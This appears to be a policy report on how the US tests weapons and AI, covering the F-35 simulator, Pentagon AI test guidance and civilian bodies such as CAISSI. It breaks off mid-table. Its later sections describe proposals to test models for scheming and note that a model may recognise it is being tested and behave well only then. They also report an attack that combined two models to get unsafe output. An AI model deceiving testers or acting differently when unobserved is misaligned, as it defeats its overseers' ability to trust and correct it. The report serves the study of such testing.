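But giving up advance approval would be a serious loss, because that power had helped the office make soldiers carry Javelin missiles a realistic distance before firing them. An office that only assessed the data could have pointed out that the test left this step out, but would have had a harder time getting the Army to add it.

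## The F-35 simulator and the sharing of test facilities

An office that can insist on a realistic test still needs facilities to run it. The Pentagon's developmental and operational testers report to different officials but use many of the same ranges, targets, simulators and records. Sharing saves a great deal of money, but a fault in one facility can give both groups misleading results, and either group may have to wait for equipment it does not control.

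### Who looks after the ranges

The operational test office took over the main test ranges in 1999 but lost them in 2004, after the Pentagon set up the Test Resource Management Center. According to the Defense Science Board's 2024 report, the centre reviews the budgets of the Pentagon's core ranges and test facilities, examines proposals to expand, merge or close them, and writes a strategic plan every four years. It also runs investment programmes for new test equipment.

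Since 2018 the centre has been part of the research and engineering organisation, which also oversees developmental testing. The operational test office can tell Congress that a range is inadequate, but the people who oversee the ranges do not report to that office.

The Defense Science Board found about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction projects at test facilities. The Pentagon had recently been spending slightly more than $100 million a year on such projects, so clearing the backlog at that rate would take about 65 years. The Pentagon cannot keep up the ranges it has, so it is not going to build a second set to give each group of testers its own.

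DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists many shortages. New missiles fly farther than the test ranges' airspace allows. The Army has no fighter aircraft to play the enemy in air defence tests and must borrow them from the other services. Two ageing ships carry instruments that every Missile Defense Agency programme needs for its flight tests. In fiscal 2025 Congress provided $530 million to replace the ships. This will pay for one new ship, but only part of its radar and part of the second ship.

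Developmental and operational testers also share models of enemy threats. Intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for operational tests of recent shipboard electronic warfare systems. If one of those models is wrong about an enemy missile's radar and the engineers have used it too, developmental testers could help tune the system to the wrong signal, and operational testers could then wrongly conclude that it works.

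### Why the F-35 needed a simulator

Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter has to fight in heavily defended areas, so its operational testers needed to see it face modern air defences. Gilmore (2016), then the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, described to the Senate Armed Services Committee five years of work to get newer threats onto the open-air ranges. The Secretary of Defense had already decided in favour, but "resistance and bureaucratic delays" had slowed the work. The F-35 did eventually fly against ground equipment that imitated the radar signals of modern missile batteries.

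The ranges still could not reproduce a complete modern defence, with the right types of missiles, aircraft and jammers in realistic numbers. Testing everything the F-35 can do in the open air could also reveal its capabilities to an adversary. Seapower's *F-35 Operational Evaluation May Resume in Mid-2020, Pentagon Tester Says* quotes a later director, Robert Behler, who called the planned simulator "the only venue available other than actual combat against peer adversaries".

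It was the second attempt at such a simulator. Lockheed Martin had been working on the first, the Verification Simulation, which both developmental and operational testers were supposed to use. The project fell far behind schedule despite $250 million of spending, and the company asked for much more money to finish it. POGO's *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy* quotes the operational test office, which blamed "inadequate leadership and management" by both the contractor and the F-35 programme office.

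A government team from the Navy and the Air Force then worked with three military intelligence centres to build the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River in Maryland. Pilots sit in cockpits with screens around them and fly together against computer-generated enemies. Lockheed Martin supplied the model of the aircraft, known as "F-35 in a box", which runs software taken from the real jet. The F-35 programme office paid for most of the simulator, but the government designed it so that other aircraft could use it.

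The team checked the simulator by repeating missions from real F-35 flight tests in it and comparing the results. It first examined the component models, then whether the models interacted correctly. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from its annual report for fiscal 2022, records that by October 2022 the accrediting officials considered 74% of the component packages likely to pass. The team had two faults left that it had to fix before the trials.

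### How the simulator delayed the verdict

The operational test plan required 64 missions in the simulator, 42% of all mission trials. In 22 of them pilots would defend against cruise missiles, and in 11 they would fight off enemy aircraft. The other 31 would combine air combat with attacks on ground targets and air defences.

The programme had once expected to hold its operational test in 2013. By 2016 the official start date was August 2017, which Gilmore called unrealistic. The formal test began in December 2018, and the simulator was still not ready when most of the flying was over:

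| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Pilots finish the open-air missions in Nevada |
| October 2019 | The Pentagon postpones the full-rate production decision, due that December |
| June 2021 | The last missile trial completes open-air testing |
| September 2023 | Pilots fly all 64 simulator missions |
| February 2024 | The operational test office issues its classified report |
| March 2024 | The Pentagon approves full-rate production |

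When Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, announced the postponement, Host (2019) reported that the simulator would delay the decision by up to 13 months, but the decision came more than four years late. DOT&E noted that the government team fell "significantly behind" its plans before making good progress in late 2019. DOT&E later wrote that the simulator would also miss 2020, which put it over three years behind schedule.

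The simulator accounts for at least 27 months of the delay. From June 2021 to September 2023, the simulator missions were the only part of the test left. Before then, the test would have been incomplete even with a perfect simulator, because faults in the aircraft's own software held up the last missile trial until June 2021.

The missing simulator delayed the verdict much more than it delayed purchases. The law holds back only full-rate production, so the Pentagon could keep buying aircraft in the meantime. The F-35 had been in production for nearly 13 years, through 15 annual batches, when officials approved full-rate production. By the end of September 2023, Lockheed Martin had built 628 F-35s for the American services, not counting aircraft assigned only to developmental testing.

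### Who controlled it

The operational test office could refuse to let the missions begin until it was satisfied with the simulator, but it could not hire more engineers, change the contract or move money into the project. Those decisions belonged largely to the programme office, whose aircraft was under test. If the test office had stopped waiting, it would have had to accept a worse simulator or judge the F-35 without 42% of its mission trials.

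None of this shows that the programme office delayed the simulator on purpose. The work was difficult, and the delay embarrassed the programme too. But the delay affected the testers more, because they could not finish their report without the simulator, while the programme office could keep receiving aircraft.

The programme office also had other uses for the simulator, and at one point it moved management of the project into its own office for training systems. DOT&E called the move "concerning", because the simulator still had to be accurate enough for scored tests. A simulator whose missiles are slightly too slow can still be useful for training pilots, but in an operational test the same error could cause an aircraft to be counted as surviving when it should have been shot down.

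A similar problem affected a laboratory that prepares the F-35's mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise and locate enemy signals. Gilmore testified that the programme office had received $45 million for the laboratory in fiscal 2013 but had not ordered the necessary equipment in time. The upgrades would not be ready until late 2019 at the earliest, after the planned operational test. A laboratory for America's foreign partners was going to be more capable than this one. Poor mission data could have spoiled the test and later been used in combat.

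A second simulator under the testers' control would have been expensive and only partly independent of the shared one. The Pentagon had already spent heavily on one simulator that failed. The testers' simulator would have needed the same aircraft software from Lockheed Martin, the same intelligence about enemy weapons and the same flight recordings to check it against. Two teams might have caught each other's programming mistakes, but a wrong estimate of an enemy radar would probably have ended up in both simulators.

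Moving control of the existing simulator costs less. After the 2023 missions, a joint Air Force and Navy organisation outside the programme office took over the simulated environment and the threat models, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 chapter on the F-35. The programme office kept responsibility for updating the F-35 model. This gives the programme less influence over the simulated threats its aircraft faces, but testers still need it to supply an up-to-date F-35 model before they can fly any missions in the simulator.

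Lockheed Martin's software rights also complicate this. The programme office told Aviation Week (*U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*) that licensing did not affect the simulator's setup for the 64 scored missions, though it was still negotiating over later versions. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2023 chapter that licensing problems had contributed to delays in modernising the simulator. To control a shared simulator, a tester therefore needs rights to the contractor's model as well as a say over the budget.

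### Accreditation

The main safeguard is accreditation, a finding by the testers that a shared simulator is good enough for a stated purpose. Accreditation lets them use a simulator that someone else built and paid for without taking the builder's word for its quality.

Several bodies had a part in accrediting the F-35 simulator. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, announced that it had finalised the accreditation. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the F-35 Executive Committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, and the programme office certified it as ready on the operational testers' recommendation. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, including some in the F-35 model and the simulated battlefield. DOT&E assessed the measures for dealing with them, judged that the testing would be adequate, and approved the remaining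 missions.

The total of 65 deficiencies means little unless we know how serious they were. A missing type of friendly aircraft might not matter in a mission to shoot down cruise missiles, but an error in how a radar detects the F-35 could matter in almost every mission. The test office's findings on effectiveness are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 65 affected the verdict. There was also pressure to accept the simulator after so many years of waiting, though there is no public evidence that it changed anyone's judgment.

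Accreditation also has a more basic limit. The team could compare the simulator only with missions that F-35s had flown, on ranges that could not reproduce the hardest threats. Agreement on these easier missions is good evidence that the models of the aircraft are sound, but weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate for the dense enemy defences it was built to examine, which no F-35 has faced. For those, the testers had to trust the intelligence behind the threat models.

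Accreditation also goes out of date. The February 2024 report assessed the F-35 in an older configuration, with a separate annex on newer software. For the next round of simulator missions, the programme had to update the model and the testers had to accredit it again. Otherwise, they would have been relying on a finding about a different version of the aircraft. In late 2024, they planned to do this work in fiscal 2026. The long wait for the first accreditation had already delayed preparations for testing the upgrades.

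Simulation can also cost more than a physical test. The Navy tested the actual carrier USS Gerald R. Ford to learn how well it would withstand nearby explosions. According to the Defense Science Board, an assessment based on models would have cost about three times as much.

### One test for both groups

In integrated testing, contractors, developmental testers and operational testers share the test itself as well as the facility. They plan one event that meets some of each group's needs, then analyse the results separately. The Defense Science Board quotes the Pentagon's slogan for this, "test once, use the data many times". Integrated testing saves flights, range time and munitions, and operational testers learn about problems earlier.

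Separate analysis protects against one group's bias or bad arithmetic. For example, the Army and the operational test office reached different verdicts on the Sergeant York gun from the same trials. But separate analysis can't make up for a condition missing from the test itself. If the enemy in a shared exercise is too weak, both groups' results will look too good, and neither group may have a second exercise to compare them with.

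When testers share an event, a failure can also affect all of them. In fiscal 2022, F-35 operational testers had to reschedule some flights because of poor preparation and trouble with the instrumentation that simulates weapon engagements during open-air tests, and some trials were invalid. If developmental testers had been relying on the same trials, they would have lost their data too.

Operational testers who help with development may become reluctant to criticise it. The F-35 is one reassuring case. Operational test crews flew early versions of a software update as an extension of the development work, partly because most of the developmental test aircraft had moved on to newer hardware. In February 2024 the crews halted the testing, citing two critical deficiencies and unstable software. According to DOT&E, they could fly the early trials without the test office's approval, but they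 needed it for the most important events, such as weapons tests and full mission trials.

Sharing can go much further in software. Kessel Run, an Air Force programme that writes software for its air operations centre, has developmental and operational testers working inside the development effort. Across all its applications, it delivers something new every 3.3 hours on average. The Defense Science Board found that the programme routinely releases software before the testers have formally finished, and that users then report the bugs they find. This is a reasonable way to save time on software that is not critical to safety, but it would be a poor way to test whether a missile launches.

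The operational test office, DOT&E, called in its March 2026 report for "more extreme measures" to greatly reduce or eliminate the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Of the 13 weapons it assessed for suitability in fiscal 2025, it had found only three suitable, so there is a good case for looking for faults earlier. But if programmes replace the final field test with data from earlier tests, the office loses its best chance to add conditions that other testers left out. An integrated test is safest when operational testers help design it and can still demand a separate trial afterwards.

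### The test data repository

Reusing data also requires that testers have access to it. Air Force officials struggled to get timely data on the T-7A, a new training aircraft, partly because cybersecurity rules made large files hard to transfer. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes the problem, which GAO had raised in an audit that December.

The operational test office relies on a digital repository at IDA, which also supplies it with analysts. This saves the office from running its own system and keeps the data near people who know how to use it. But access depends on a contract, which is why the office lost access for about two months in 2025. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should develop its own repository.

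A government repository would remove the risk of a lapsed contract, but the operational test office would still depend on whoever ran it. The Test Resource Management Center is already developing a system to bring test data together. If that system became the only repository, the office would depend for its evidence on the same organisation that oversees developmental testing. The office would need a guaranteed right to the raw data, including data from failed or discarded trials, because a summary could hide the same fault from both groups.

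Data are much cheaper to duplicate than a range or a simulator. With its own copy, the operational test office could keep working during a contract dispute. But the copy would contain any faulty sensor readings or mislabelled trials that were in the original.

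## How the American military tests its own AI

The Pentagon already divides AI testing between developmental and operational testers, much as it does for aircraft and missiles. A third body, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, issues its own testing guidance.

### Three offices with overlapping jobs

The Department of Defense's operational test office set out its rules in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The most distinctive rule divides the data into four sets. Developers train a model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves and include examples unlike those in the training data. If developers could see this set, they might build a model that did well on it but badly in the field.

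Live-fire testers must now also try to corrupt an AI system's data, deceive it with misleading inputs and extract information from it.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the developmental testing office, offers advice rather than rules. It recommends that government testers join a project early, check that they will be able to test each requirement, and report what could go wrong as well as what the system can do. The Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems that September. The chief AI office has the broadest responsibilities. The operational test office's manual makes it responsible for setting policy on writing testable requirements for AI, publishing testing methods, and working with the other two offices on common tools.

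These jobs overlap. Field tests typically examine whether troops trust a system too much or too little, but the guidebook also assigns this question to developmental testers. The manual lets operational testers examine a model on its own and monitor its training, which is normally developmental work. This is optional, but they must test the model inside the complete system, with its users. Some overlap is useful, since the V-22's worst hazard fell into a gap between the two groups' tests. But a programme manager may have to reconcile three sets of guidance on a single test.

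None of this guidance covers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, in much detail. The operational test office excluded it from the manual until test methods mature. The developmental testing office called testing generative AI "still in its infancy" and left much of the subject to a later edition. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon nevertheless hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes of advanced AI for military use, according to *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025).

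### The reorganisations of 2025 and 2026

Until August 2025 the chief AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. That month the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, put it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose organisation already included the developmental testing office. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the move as "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's first AI centre, thought it signalled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, disagreed, saying the change had given the office an opportunity to move much faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

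Further reforms in January 2026 confirmed the under secretary, Emil Michael, as head of six innovation organisations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* lists the chief AI office among them, along with the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the test ranges. The operational test office remains outside this structure and has about half its former civilian posts.

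Shanahan and Mapes were both talking about how quickly the Pentagon would adopt AI. For testing, it matters more that the organisation responsible for spreading AI also employs the people who write most of the guidance on testing it. Congress ended a similar conflict of interest in 1983 by taking operational testing away from the Pentagon's chief buyer. Operational testers still report separately, so the old arrangement has not fully returned. But they lack detailed procedures for testing the generative AI that the Pentagon is now buying.

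In December 2025 Congress also put the head of the chief AI office in charge of a team that must write a single assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 (provision reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The framework must cover performance, testing, ethics and security, so it will deal with both fitness for use and risk. The team must include the under secretary for research and the services' acquisition chiefs, but the law lets the Secretary of Defense decide whether to add anyone from the operational test office.

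The Secretary must use the framework to assess every major AI system by January 2028. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and meet other conditions. A targeting tool with 200 operators would therefore be exempt from this requirement, however serious its mistakes could be.

### What changes when a system learns from data

The developmental testing office blames most of the new difficulties on machine learning. A trained model learns its rules from examples instead of having them written by programmers, so testers have to examine the training data as well as the finished system. If the data contain no examples of snow, for instance, the model may fail in winter.

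Ordinary testing also depends on inferring how a system will behave between test points. An aircraft that flies steadily at 300 and 400 knots will almost certainly do so at 350. Physics can cause sudden changes, as it does near the speed of sound, but engineers know where to expect them. With many learned models, a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output, and no theory predicts where this will happen. The office warns in its guidebook that standard statistical test plans tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are.

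The office expects testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. They can estimate the average by sampling typical conditions. To find the worst case, they attack the system repeatedly and use each result to choose the next attack. These two tasks closely resemble fitness-for-use testing and risk evaluation, but the office assigns both to developmental testers. So different methods may not require different organisations, although the guidebook gives no evidence that one team does both well.

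Performance also depends on how people use the system. The same image recogniser could help an analyst who has an hour to check its answers but endanger a gunner who has five seconds. The office wants developmental testers to help work out how troops should use a system while engineers can still change the design. It also wants them to test whether operators can notice bad behaviour and switch the system off.

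### A final test for a model that keeps changing

The F-35's operational test took just over five years from its formal start to the operational test office's report. A developer that replaced its AI model every four months would go through about 15 versions in that time, and a verdict on the first version would not help much with a decision about the fifteenth.

The legal checkpoint before the Pentagon buys a weapon in quantity also fits software poorly. There may be no comparable moment, because a model that works for ten people can be given to ten thousand at little extra cost.

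Some legislators want new models to arrive even sooner. A subcommittee draft from May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would set a goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, though the systems would still have to meet existing test requirements. Thirty days is enough time for automated tests and some attacks by experts, but hardly enough to plan a field exercise. Another section would require rules for fielding systems quickly after their model changes, and operational tests proportionate to the risk.

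Both test offices accept that testing must continue after troops receive a system. The operational test office's manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what would trigger new tests. Testers must help detect drift, a growing difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. They must also support ways to return to an earlier version if the new one doesn't work properly.

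Programme offices may not find or follow these instructions. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI project and an ordinary software project through the Pentagon's planning steps for buying software. They found that the core guidance gave little or no direction on when to retrain a model or how to manage drift, and concluded that AI controls were scattered across supplementary documents. Their list of 20 documents that buyers may need does not include the operational test office's manual, so they may have missed some useful instructions, and a buyer working from the same list would miss them too.

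A large field test is still worth doing. Crews' habits and procedures usually change more slowly than the software, so much of what testers learn about them could remain true for the next version. Testers could run their withheld examples on every new version and repeat the field trial when the model's role or behaviour changes noticeably. They would have to keep adding examples because developers can learn something from each set of scores, and the manual lists this as an option. This would require testers to stay with a system for years, and the operational test office now has fewer people to oversee that work.

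### The 2026 study of AI agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether current testing methods could support such a promise. An agent here is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often keeping a memory.

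The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also conducted about a dozen interviews with specialists in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They worked out what testers must assume about a system for their methods to give valid results, and identified eight assumptions in four groups. They argue that agents weaken all eight:

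| What testers normally assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance | It chooses sources and tools as it works |
| Results repeat, and stay valid until someone changes the system | Small differences grow over many steps, and stored memories alter later behaviour |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free-form text, and sound outputs can conflict when combined |
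| A person can follow what the system is doing and intervene in time | It may produce decisions faster than an officer can check them |

In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval force. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits the agent's guesses mixed in with its observations and cannot tell them apart. These stored guesses also affect what the agent does next, but nothing prompts a new test because the software version has not changed.

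Combining parts poses the most serious problem for a test sequence that begins with components. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker used two models together and got unsafe results 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it shows why operational testers can't rely on a developmental test of each model and a short trial of the whole system.

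The researchers think testers can still support narrower claims, for example that an agent is trustworthy in one role, under stated conditions, with measured variation between runs. They want test evidence to have an expiry condition, and they want a named official to be responsible for what remains unknown. Testers could also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it some of the inputs that the system in service receives, and see how far the two have diverged.

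The study has clear limits. The researchers relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. They chose interviewees through personal relationships. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods rather than by testing a military system. They also left for later work the question of how to test the human supervision that the Pentagon has promised.

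### Testing for deception in both halves

Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with people's intentions. In October 2025 they proposed that the military and the intelligence agencies test for scheming in both stages of the existing process. Developmental testers would first look for deceptive conduct in a controlled setting and check whether the safeguards around the model would contain it. Models that did well enough would go on to operational testers, who would repeat the work under realistic conditions, starting with low-stakes tasks and unclassified information. They would refer any worrying behaviour back to the developmental testers for closer study.

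Before testing, agencies would decide how much bad behaviour they could accept for each use. Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody can yet set a precise threshold. They also suggest making a company's production contract depend on the results, which would give the buyer a decision point like the one for weapons.

A test that found no deception would have limited value. If testers saw none in 3,000 trials, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. A model handling 100,000 similar tasks might still deceive its users up to 100 times. Even this calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and Richard and colleagues doubt both assumptions for agents.

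The proposal would make risk evaluation part of both developmental and operational testing, with no separate body for it. Repeating the tests makes sense because a model might behave well in a laboratory but badly once it has real permissions and fewer signs that it is being tested. The route for reporting problems back to developmental testers would also have helped the V-22 programme, whose pilots left some early warnings unreported.

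But many military programmes may use the same commercial model, and each would have to repeat similar tests, perhaps with staff who had never run them. A specialist body could examine the model once and leave each programme to test its own use of it. Two groups sharing the job might also each rely on the other, as the V-22's testers did. The proposal deals mainly with a model's own behaviour, so someone else would still have to assess what an outsider could do with it.

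Experience could settle part of this disagreement. If operational testers regularly caught deception that developmental testers had missed, and programmes then fixed it, that would be good evidence for including such tests in both developmental and operational testing. If the second round rarely added anything while outside specialists kept finding problems in the same models, the case for a separate body would be stronger. A second round that found nothing would be hard to interpret on its own, because a capable model might have recognised that it was being tested both times.

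## How the United States divides the testing of civilian AI

Outside the Pentagon, the government already has a specialist body that could examine a commercial model once for everyone who uses it. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). It took its current name in autumn 2026, around the time President Trump ordered officials to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

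CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, share the work of looking for dangerous capabilities. Another part of NIST measures how well models perform, and federal agencies test the systems they want to use.

| Tester | What it examines | Must developers take part? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
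| CAISSI | Serious risks, and some performance | No | It has stopped publishing its evaluation reports |
| NSA | Ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks | No, but the NSA can still label a model | Neither the tests nor the threshold |
| NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division | Performance on hidden data | No | Named scores on a leaderboard |
| Each federal agency | The systems it plans to use | Only if they want the agency's business | An inventory of the agency's AI uses |

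### A classified threshold for cyber ability

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

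A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a group of early users that the developer and the government choose together. One aim is to let organisations that run critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers get similar tools.

The threshold covers only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its users, would not qualify on those grounds. The order requires officials to consult NIST but does not mention CAISSI. In practice, CAISSI has a role in the testing framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

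Some officials had earlier talked of creating an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before they are sold. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final order ruled out compulsory licensing. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, still objected that the scheme was only partly voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," Koopman wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The order gives developers no way to contest the label, and the NSA need not tell them about it. But the label does not oblige developers to do anything, so any harm would probably come from customers learning of it.

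Officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September, the government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved.

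There are good reasons to keep the test questions and thresholds secret. Developers could train a model on published questions or aim just below a published threshold, and some questions might help attackers. These reasons apply less to the terms on which companies hand over their models or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Marcus describes the framework as a way of deciding which models companies can release. The order does not authorise that, but outsiders cannot check how voluntary the framework is in practice while it stays secret.

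The choice of the NSA also has a drawback abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* predicts that very few foreign governments will trust an American spy agency to certify AI systems for them. But the agency has more experience of real cyberattacks than almost any civilian body, so it is well placed to judge whether a model's hacking skills are serious.

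### Testing whether a model works

NIST began its AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. An organisation that has a task for AI gives NIST data that no developer has seen, and developers submit models to be tested on those data. NIST (2026) promises to publish each model's name and scores, with a measure of the uncertainty. The hidden data serve the same purpose as the examples that military testers keep from developers.

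The first three tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST). The programme opened with results from a single model. NIST wants to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases but has set no dates. It will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. Developers with weak models can choose not to submit them, so the leaderboard may make the field as a whole look better than it is.

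These tests also run a model on a data set, without users. They could show whether a model recognises a hazard in photographs, but not whether an emergency dispatcher would notice its warning in time. Under NIST's draft framework for custom evaluations, an organisation would choose a set of "Events", like the contests in a decathlon, to collect data on whatever it needs to know. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October (NIST).

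Agencies' own tests come closest to the military's operational testing. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies for the President, issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in real use. An agency that cannot see the vendor's model or data may test the system by sending it questions and studying its answers. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must also review an assessment of the system's likely effects.

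That reviewer still works for the agency that wants the system, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The Air Force had a similar problem before 1974, when the commands waiting for new aircraft also ran the operational tests.

### A division that nobody planned

Nobody seems to have set out to separate risk evaluation from fitness-for-use testing. Worry about AI-assisted hacking prompted the 2026 order, which does not mention testing whether a model can do useful work. NIST offered its July programme as a neutral service to researchers, and the budget office wrote its rules to help agencies adopt AI while protecting the public. The AI Safety Institute was created under a different administration, which had relied on companies' voluntary promises about safety.

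The separation is also incomplete. CAISSI and the performance testers both belong to NIST, whose director, Arvind Raman, has been CAISSI's acting head since July (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). David Packard's 1971 reform of the Pentagon likewise left one official in charge of both kinds of test.

The order does not require the NSA to tell a civilian agency what it has learned about a model the agency is about to use. An agency could approve an assistant for its staff without knowing that the NSA considers the same model unusually good at breaking into networks. The V-22's testers worked on the same aircraft programme and had a formal handover. Civilian AI has no comparable handover, so a hazard could go unexamined even if every tester did its job well.

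### How independent CAISSI is

CAISSI has had trouble keeping a director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the post had no permanent holder in November. The President may also remove the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but must give Congress the reasons. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute without a law requiring such an explanation, so its director has less protection after an unwelcome evaluation result.

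The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and about a thirty-fifth of what Congress provided for operational testing of weapons in fiscal 2025. But the money comes from the government, not from the companies being tested. OpenAI has itself asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

A small budget also makes outside help attractive. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI, published DualChem, the first test from a partnership it began with the centre in February 2025. The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 models. The typical model answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models often recognised that a question might be dangerous but answered it anyway (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark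 through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

The government chose the subject, and Scale contributed its experience in building tests. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the work in any field officials cared about, but that the government should analyse the results and make the decisions. This arrangement makes efficient use of $10 million. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. There is no sign that this affected DualChem, but a government that relied on Scale for all its tests would need to know who could see the questions.

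CAISI's access to AI models depends on the companies that develop them. Earlier agreements let NIST examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but they did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the results, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. The 2026 order promises access to "the Federal Government" but does not reserve any for CAISI. By contrast, the Pentagon's Director has a legal right to the military's test records.

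The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Two months later, Scale published DualChem. The Pentagon's test office removed its annual reports from its website the same summer, but it must still send them to Congress by law. Order 14409 does not require a report to Congress on any model.

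### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters, summarising the report, said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISSI's leaders closer to the officials making decisions on AI.

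The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported on 8 November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is hard to judge from outside because no public document sets out who may see a draft finding or ask for changes.

Supporters argue that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence, because CAISI is several levels below the President in a department concerned mainly with trade and industry, and findings that never reach AI policymakers are of little use. The armed services' field testers had the same problem before the 1970s. The Pentagon's Director now reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, so being close to a powerful official does not by itself end a tester's independence.

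However, the Director also reports to Congress, and the Secretary cannot edit that report. CAISSI's staff would be closer to the White House and would have no second body to report to. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. One of them, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice while the centre publishes nothing.

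The extra money is only a possibility, and in early November the centre's allocation was $10 million a year. The move would be much easier to defend if the centre had a bigger budget and had to send Congress its unedited reports.

### One report on DeepSeek's models

At the end of September 2025, while it was still publishing, the centre answered both of the main questions about AI in one report. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The testers used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, and checked how the models handled political topics.

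| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
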